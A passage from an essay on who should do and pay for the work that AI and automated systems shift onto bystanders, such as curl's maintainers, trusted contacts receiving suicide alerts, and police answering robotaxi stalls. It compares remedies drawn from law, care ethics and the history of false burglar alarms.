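The strongest argument for all these reports is that the flaws already existed. In June 2026, curl fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities in a single release. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that one of them had been in the software for 25 years. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, according to Stenberg's post *Actual curl rewrites in rust*.

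Most of these were minor. The exception was a flaw that Luna Tong of Anthropic found on 15 September using the company's new scanner. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading a file to it. Stenberg called the report awesome, and the team confirmed the flaw within hours. An attack would have required a file of about the right size, knowledge of the victim's machine and a precise arrangement of its memory, so the most likely result was a crash. Stenberg still rated the flaw high severity, the first in curl since 2023, and the team brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. The finding is a good reason to take Anthropic's tools more seriously than he did after May's scan, when he called the excitement about Mythos mostly marketing.

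If criminals had found September's flaw first, curl's users would have had no fix to install. With perhaps thirty billion copies of curl in use, catching even one such flaw early could justify many hours spent on lesser reports. The duplicate reports at the Linux kernel support the same conclusion, since an attacker could also find a flaw that several strangers found independently.

The case for sending maintainers every possible flaw is weaker than the case for sending them the serious ones. Many of the reports curl receives describe situations that never arise, and Stenberg points out that issuing CVE numbers for these protects nobody and makes work for everyone who has to act on them. Handling these reports also takes time away from serious ones. A sender who ranked findings by how likely they were to hurt real users, and sent the worst first with tested patches, would keep most of the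 benefit while making much less work for maintainers.

### Asking more of the sender

People who report flaws could do more of the work. Stenberg asks them to open with a paragraph in their own words that explains the problem and the harm it could do. He calls this a reality check, because someone who can't write it hasn't understood the flaw, and it also saves the security team a lot of time. He would also like reporters to find the earliest version of the software that has the flaw, and to stay available for questions until the team has dealt with it.

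Security teams can't enforce such requests too strictly. If curl rejected a badly written report of a real flaw, its users would remain exposed. Stenberg has also rejected charging a small fee per report, partly because it would deter some people who had found real problems. But meeting a requirement for a working reproducer and a tested patch takes an honest reporter much less work than it did a few years ago, because AI can now produce both. Anthropic, with its own models and six security firms under contract, could meet that requirement more easily than almost anyone else who reports flaws to curl.

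## Who should carry the work, and who should pay for it

Most arguments about bystanders are about who should pay for the work rather than who should do it. The curl maintainers are the right people to decide whether a repair to curl is safe, because they know the code, but that doesn't mean they should work for free. Someone else can pay, as when a city sends firefighters to move a stalled robotaxi and bills the company.

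### Reasons to charge the builder

The simplest argument is that whoever profits from a risk should bear its costs. This argument fits robotaxis well. Waymo collects the fares, but when its cars stopped during the San Francisco power cut, public dispatchers had to keep calling the company. Passengers benefit too, but they would pay part of any charge through higher fares.

The argument works less well for curl. The flaws that Anthropic reports were already in the software, although models like Anthropic's make them more dangerous by helping attackers find them. The companies that profit most from curl are probably the many that build it into their products without paying for it. The principle therefore gives curl's maintainers a claim against several parties but no way to divide the bill among them.

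Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, proposed a different test in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to charge the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party best placed to judge whether a precaution is worthwhile and to take it, even if that party has done nothing wrong. Amazon is clearly the cheapest cost avoider for its child-abuse reports, because it could have found out from a small sample that nearly all of them were false.

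In school monitoring, it is harder to decide who should pay for false alarms, because both the vendor and the school district can reduce them. Gaggle can train its software to recognise homework for all its customers, which no single school could do. But the district in Lawrence, Kansas, knew it had a photography class and reduced false alerts by changing its own settings. A sensible contract might charge Gaggle only for false alarms that continue after a district has set up the software properly.

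Charging for false alarms can also make a builder too cautious. In the invented example of a million chatbot users, the detector produces 9,990 false alerts. Suppose the builder must pay $30 for each, roughly an hour of the recipient's time, and that five minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2.50:

| Invented example | No reviewers | With reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing 10,890 alerts | $0 | $27,225 |
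| False alerts sent | 9,990 | 999 |
| Charge for false alerts | $299,700 | $29,970 |
| Total cost to the builder | $299,700 | $57,195 |
| Real cases the reviewers reject | 0 | 90 |

Hiring reviewers saves the builder about $242,500, or $2,700 for each person in danger whose friend is not alerted as a result. American regulators value a life saved at more than $10 million, so if one alert in a thousand prevented a suicide, each lost alert would be worth over $10,000. Saving the recipients' time is therefore a poor reason for review here. A better reason is that without review, friends of about 9,000 people would be wrongly told that those people might be suicidal.

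If builders are charged for false alarms, they also need a matching penalty for missed cases, or they will save money by sending fewer alerts, including valid ones. American law on child-abuse images encourages too many reports because it fines only failures to report.

The third argument comes from philosophers who write about care. In *Love's Labor* (1999), Eva Kittay argues that people who look after someone dependent become dependent themselves, because they have less time and energy for their own interests. She calls the support that others owe them *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a mother so that the mother can look after her baby. Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), describes the "privileged irresponsibility" of people who can ignore the need for care because somebody else always deals with it.

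Tronto's phrase suits OpenAI, which left the care of the Kenyan data workers to Sama. The workers may have been exploited even though they wanted to keep their jobs. A deal can benefit both sides and still be unfair if one side takes nearly all the gain because the other has nowhere else to go. The remedy in that case is to pay the workers more and look after them properly, as the union protocols demand, rather than cancel the contract.

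Kittay's argument suits trusted contacts better than the argument from profit does. Offering someone $30 for ringing a suicidal friend would be odd and slightly insulting. A follow-up call to the contact from a trained person, as in Cheryl King's trial, is close to what Kittay means by doulia.

### Reasons to leave the cost where it falls

People have a duty to help others in serious danger when they can do so without giving up much. In Peter Singer's example from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), anyone walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. A friend who gets an alert surely has a similar duty to pick up the phone.

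But this duty doesn't settle who should pay. If the child fell in because the pond's owner had left a gate open, the passer-by must still wade in, but the owner should pay for the clothes and shut the gate. The duty also applies only while the burden stays small, which is doubtful for a friend who keeps checking on someone for months and untrue for curl's maintainers.

A second objection is that the public already pays police and firefighters to respond to emergencies. Fire crews don't normally bill a family for putting out a kitchen fire, and if they did, some families would call too late. This argument is strong for rare accidents and for private individuals, but much weaker for a company whose cars need help every week, because the company can predict that work and reduce it. Austin's calls about sleeping passengers look like a predictable operating cost.

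Builders can also reply that their systems do more good than harm. This may well be true of Waymo's cars, but it doesn't show that the public should pay for the delays. If the benefits are larger than the costs, a charge that covers the costs will leave most of the benefit.

The practical version of this reply is more convincing, because a charge could make a company withdraw something useful. Waymo earns fares, so it would probably keep operating if charged. OpenAI earns nothing directly from Trusted Contact and could avoid a charge on each alert by closing the feature. Charges therefore suit companies that create work for others while making money. When a company offers a safety feature voluntarily, a duty to support the people who receive its alerts is less likely to make the company withdraw it.

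### Consent when a friend might go without help

Trusted contacts have agreed to the role, unlike fire crews or curl's maintainers. Consent is valid only if people understand what they are agreeing to and are free to refuse. OpenAI explains the role quite well, but it has not published how often its alerts are wrong, so people who accept cannot know how likely a false alarm is. Daniel Motaung alleges a much worse failure in his lawsuit. If the job advertisements were misleading, as he claims, applicants could not have understood what they were accepting.

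Whether a contact is free to refuse is a harder question, because they may reasonably fear that if they say no, nobody will be told when their friend is in danger. But a lack of good alternatives does not by itself make consent invalid. A patient who agrees to an operation because she would otherwise die has still consented, and so has a friend who reluctantly accepts the role out of affection. It would be patronising to tell either of them that their decision didn't count.

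It matters more whether the party asking for consent has made refusal needlessly hard. OpenAI limited each account to one contact, though it isn't responsible for how few friends a user has. If a user could name several contacts, as the adolescents in King's trial did, any one of them could refuse without leaving the user alone. Allowing more contacts would probably make consent freer than any rewording of the invitation would.

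Consent can also go out of date. Someone who accepted in spring may have a newborn or depression by autumn. Messaging the contact every few months to check whether they still want the role would be an easy way to deal with this. Agreeing to a role also doesn't mean agreeing to bear every burden that comes with it. A pool with a volunteer lifeguard, for example, still has to buy the rescue equipment.

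### The moral crumple zone

Bystanders may also have to take the blame when something goes wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her two main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, so the autopilot could not work, and the plane switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. A junior pilot pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing.

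The stall warning then misled them. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators blamed a combination of equipment, training and the crew's response, but American news coverage concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes or that automation has made flying much safer, but she objects to how regulators define failure. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot can have failed when the handover goes wrong.

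Her other main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. Early headlines blamed human error, even though the operators had no gauge that directly showed the water level and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging.

Elish's account of autopilots and blame also applies well to a friend who sleeps through an alert. If a builder counts an alert as a success once it has been delivered, the friend is blamed for everything that goes wrong afterwards, despite having even less control than the pilots had. People can also be blamed for a system they don't operate. Elish suggests this happened to other motorists in crashes with Google's early driverless cars. Google attributed nearly all of these crashes to human error, but many were rear-end collisions, and the cars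 may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected.

In other ways the idea fits the friend poorly. Elish writes about public blame, which she expects to form soon after a widely reported accident. A friend who missed a message is more likely to blame themselves in private, whatever OpenAI's disclaimer says. The idea would fit much better if a company, sued over a user's death, argued in court that it had alerted the contact and the contact had done nothing. No builder seems to have done this yet. Builders could rule it out by promising contacts in advance never to use a contact's response as a defence.

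### What European law requires

The EU AI Act is unusual in having rules about the people who oversee AI systems, but the rules cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that sort job applications. Article 14 requires builders to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Builders must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

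The European Commission's *Article 26* requires *deployers*, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Few of the bystanders described so far have all four. The article does not mention pay, hours or counselling, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them by amending the Act. The amendments came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education. For AI in certain regulated products, such as toys, the date is August 2028.

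The amendments also weakened a more general duty, which had required organisations that build or use AI to ensure that their staff knew enough about it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that this was a burden on smaller companies, and that organisations now need only take measures to support their staff's knowledge. The duty also covers other people who operate or use AI on an organisation's behalf, which might include a contractor's reviewers but is unlikely to include a user's friend.

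Article 26 has no paragraph on outsiders who receive alerts. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes anyone using AI for "a personal non-professional activity", so a trusted contact is not a deployer. OpenAI has not assigned the contact to oversee ChatGPT either, and the Act's drafters don't seem to have had such people in mind.

A school counsellor in Europe would be in a better position if the monitoring software counted as high-risk and the school had assigned her to oversee it, because the school would then have to give her training and support. Police officers who move driverless cars would get little from either article, because the EU regulates cars mainly through separate vehicle laws. Legislators could fill much of this gap by requiring deployers to support anyone to whom they routinely send alerts.

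### The firefighter's rule

Under the *firefighter's rule*, an old US doctrine that many states still apply in some form, injured firefighters and police officers generally cannot sue the person whose carelessness caused the emergency they responded to. Judges have reasoned that responders accept such dangers as part of the job, and that the public already compensates them through wages and injury benefits. Some judges also worried that people might not call for help if responders could sue them.

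If a robotaxi stalls because of its maker's negligence and a police officer hurts her back moving it, she probably could not sue the company in a state that applies the rule strictly. She would have a better chance if the car drove off while she was leaning into it, because several states allow claims for careless acts committed after the responder arrives. California does so when the person responsible knew, or should have known, that the responder was there. A company whose car has cameras on every side would find it hard to deny knowing that. New Jersey abolished the rule in the 1990s.

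Volunteers often have stronger rights than professionals. Under the *rescue doctrine*, someone who negligently puts another person in danger may also be liable to a rescuer who gets hurt. A friend who crashes while driving to a suicidal user's flat could in principle sue a chatbot's builder under this doctrine, but would have to show that the builder's negligence had caused the danger, which would be difficult. If the software had only detected an existing danger, the friend would have no claim.

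These doctrines cover injuries, not time spent helping. In 1983 a federal appeals court refused to let Flagstaff, Arizona, recover from a railway the cost of the city's emergency response to a train derailment. The court held that the public normally pays for such services unless legislators decide otherwise. Cities therefore usually need a statute, such as the one behind California's new robotaxi penalties, before they can collect money from a company that repeatedly calls out their emergency crews.

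### The burglar-alarm precedent

Police forces have already faced much of this argument over burglar alarms. Private companies sold the alarms, sensors and software set them off, and public employees responded. Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan (2020), in *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response*, report that 94% to 99% of the alarms American police respond to are false. In the early 2000s, false alarms took up the equivalent of 35,000 police officers' time.

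In 1999, Salt Lake City police responded to 8,236 alarms, of which 23 justified a report of any kind. Officers had become complacent and took 40 minutes on average to arrive. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001), false alarms made up 12% of all dispatched calls and cost nearly $500,000 a year. Fines recovered about $150,000 of that, and taxpayers covered the rest for the 12% of homes and businesses that had alarms. The department quotes a study that says alarm dealers "view police as a gift to their business."

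The city first tried fining alarm owners. A 1994 ordinance allowed four free false alarms and charged $100 for the fifth. False alarms fell by 16% in the first year and rose by 13% in the next. Many owners did nothing until they were near their fifth false alarm, and most false alarms came from new owners who did not yet know how to use their systems. Owners also had to pay for false alarms caused by faulty equipment or bad installation. Calabresi would presumably have thought this a mistake, since the installer was better placed to prevent those alarms.

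From December 2000, the Salt Lake City Police Department responded to a burglar alarm only after a private guard had confirmed signs of a crime. It exempted gun shops and alarms that a person had set off, such as a shop assistant's panic button. Guards had instructions to look and report, and not to enter the building or chase anyone. If a guard found a broken window, the police treated the call as a possible burglary in progress and came quickly.

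The effect on police work was immediate, as the figures in the Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* show:

| Year | Alarm responses by police | Valid alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 8,236 | 23 |
| 2000 | 9,439 | 64 |
| 2001 | 898 | 5 |
| 2002 | 803 | 10 |
| 2007 | 635 | 8 |

The rule stopped most false alarms from reaching the police. Police responses fell by 90% in a year, which freed about 8,500 officer hours. The alarms that police still attended were as unreliable as before, because nearly all the panic alarms were false too.

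Whether the public became safer is less certain. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mixture of nine other cities, chosen to resemble it before the change. They estimate that the city had 26% fewer burglaries a year than it would have had without the rule, but they had only three years of earlier data and do not claim that the rule caused the difference. Recorded burglaries rose from 2,169 in 2000 to 2,512 in 2002 but later fell, and there is no sign that burglary got out of control. Police reached the most urgent calls in five and a half minutes in 2002, down from 12 in 2000, although the end of roadworks in those years may also have helped.

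Alarm owners paid for the change, usually about $5 a month for guard service. Blackstone and colleagues estimate that the average owner ended up $103 a year worse off, while households that did not set off false alarms gained $9. Only about one household in six had an alarm, but on these figures the owners' combined losses still exceeded everyone else's gains. Some of what the owners lost became income for the guard companies. The case for the rule therefore rests more on faster police responses and the fairness of making people pay for their own alarms than on overall savings.

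The same figures help explain why few cities copied the rule. Alarm companies and their customers each had much more to lose than anyone else had to gain. The Utah Alarm Association took out a full-page newspaper advertisement against the proposal. The companies' fears had some basis, since the city issued 62% fewer new alarm permits in the five years after the change than in the five years before.

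The industry also has more respectable objections. Keefer (2024), in *Some Cities Are Requiring Alarm Verification for Response*, counts Seattle as only the 19th of 18,000 American police agencies to adopt a verification rule in 24 years. Eleven others, including Dallas and San Jose, tried it and dropped it after complaints and worries about crime. Keefer, a retired police chief who works for an alarm industry coalition, also objects that Seattle gave less than three weeks' notice and held no public hearings. Other critics point out that police are better trained than guards and guards may be far away in rural areas.

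The rule also gave the job to someone else with little power. Private guards earn about 47% of what police officers do, and Salt Lake City offered them a three-hour course. A guard who goes alone to a warehouse at night faces some of the danger that the officer used to face. Unlike a fire crew stuck behind a robotaxi, the guard was hired for this work and is paid for it. But a builder that meets a checking requirement by hiring the cheapest reviewers it can find, as happened with data workers in Kenya, moves the burden without making it fairer.

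### Comparing the remedies

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms* compares 15 ways of dealing with the problem, most of which have a counterpart for AI alerts. Five kinds of remedy seem worth considering for bystanders:

| Remedy | Works best for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before sending | Large numbers of false alarms | Delays or rejects some real cases |
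| Fees for the sender | Companies that create work while earning money | Can discourage useful alerts |
| Training and support | Friends and others who rarely get an alert | Does not reduce the number of alerts |
| Limits on volume | Volunteers with a backlog | May hold back something urgent |
| A right to withdraw | People whom someone else can replace | Little use in an emergency |

Checking alerts is the most effective remedy when most of them are false, but only if the check is good. Requiring alarm companies to phone two numbers before calling the police cut false alarms by 25% to 40%, far less than sending a guard did. Listening to the building through a microphone did not help much either. Police in London and three American cities reported that 80% to 96% of the alarms companies had checked this way were still false. A builder that announces "human review" should therefore also publish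 what share of the alerts that get through are real.

The delay that checking causes is also more serious when a suicidal person may die than when a burglar may escape with a television before a guard arrives. Police in Salt Lake City kept responding directly to alarms that people had set off on purpose, and chatbots could follow the same principle. If a user asks ChatGPT to alert a friend, no reviewer needs to decide whether the request is justified, though someone might check for obvious pranks.

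Fees have a mixed record. Seattle came to believe that fining owners did little, and it now charges the alarm companies $115 for each false burglar alarm that officers attend, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*. The Seattle Police Department acknowledges in *Monitored Alarms* that the companies commonly pass the fee on to customers. The fee can still serve its purpose, because customers can then look for a company with fewer false alarms. Fees also seem to work better alongside other measures. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department, reports that false alarms fell by about 60% in Seattle and in Montgomery County, Maryland, after they combined fines with registration and stricter checks by the companies. Since October 2024, Seattle has also required evidence of a crime, such as video or a witness, before it sends anyone.

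Training has had mixed results. Phoenix reported that as few as 10% of the people who took its class on false alarms had another false alarm, but Memphis had no such success. The most effective lessons came from installers who showed customers how to use their own equipment. Police often ended up teaching the classes, which the Center questions because the alarms are a private product. The same concern applies to Waymo's training for firefighters. For a trusted contact, however, support after an alert is probably the most useful remedy.

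Limiting the number of reports forces the sender to choose which ones to submit. Los Angeles stopped responding to unverified alarms from any address with two false alarms in a year, and raised its fines at the same time. Alarm calls fell by about half. A limit on reports would suit software flaws, because a sender with 45 findings who was allowed to submit only five would have to work out which five mattered. It would be reckless for suicide alerts or new images of child abuse, because a case left out could be the most serious one.

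The right to withdraw protects the person who leaves, and it also gives people bargaining power. Salt Lake City's lawyers had advised that police had no legal duty to answer every alarm, so the department could refuse to come, and the alarm companies then had to arrange guards. curl's maintainers had some of the same power when they closed their inbox for July, although the flaws in their software remained. A fire crew stuck behind a driverless taxi has no such power, because refusing to move the car would hurt the people waiting for the crew. A friend who receives an alert is in much the same position. Recipients who cannot refuse depend most on legislators to make builders check their alerts, pay for the work or provide support.
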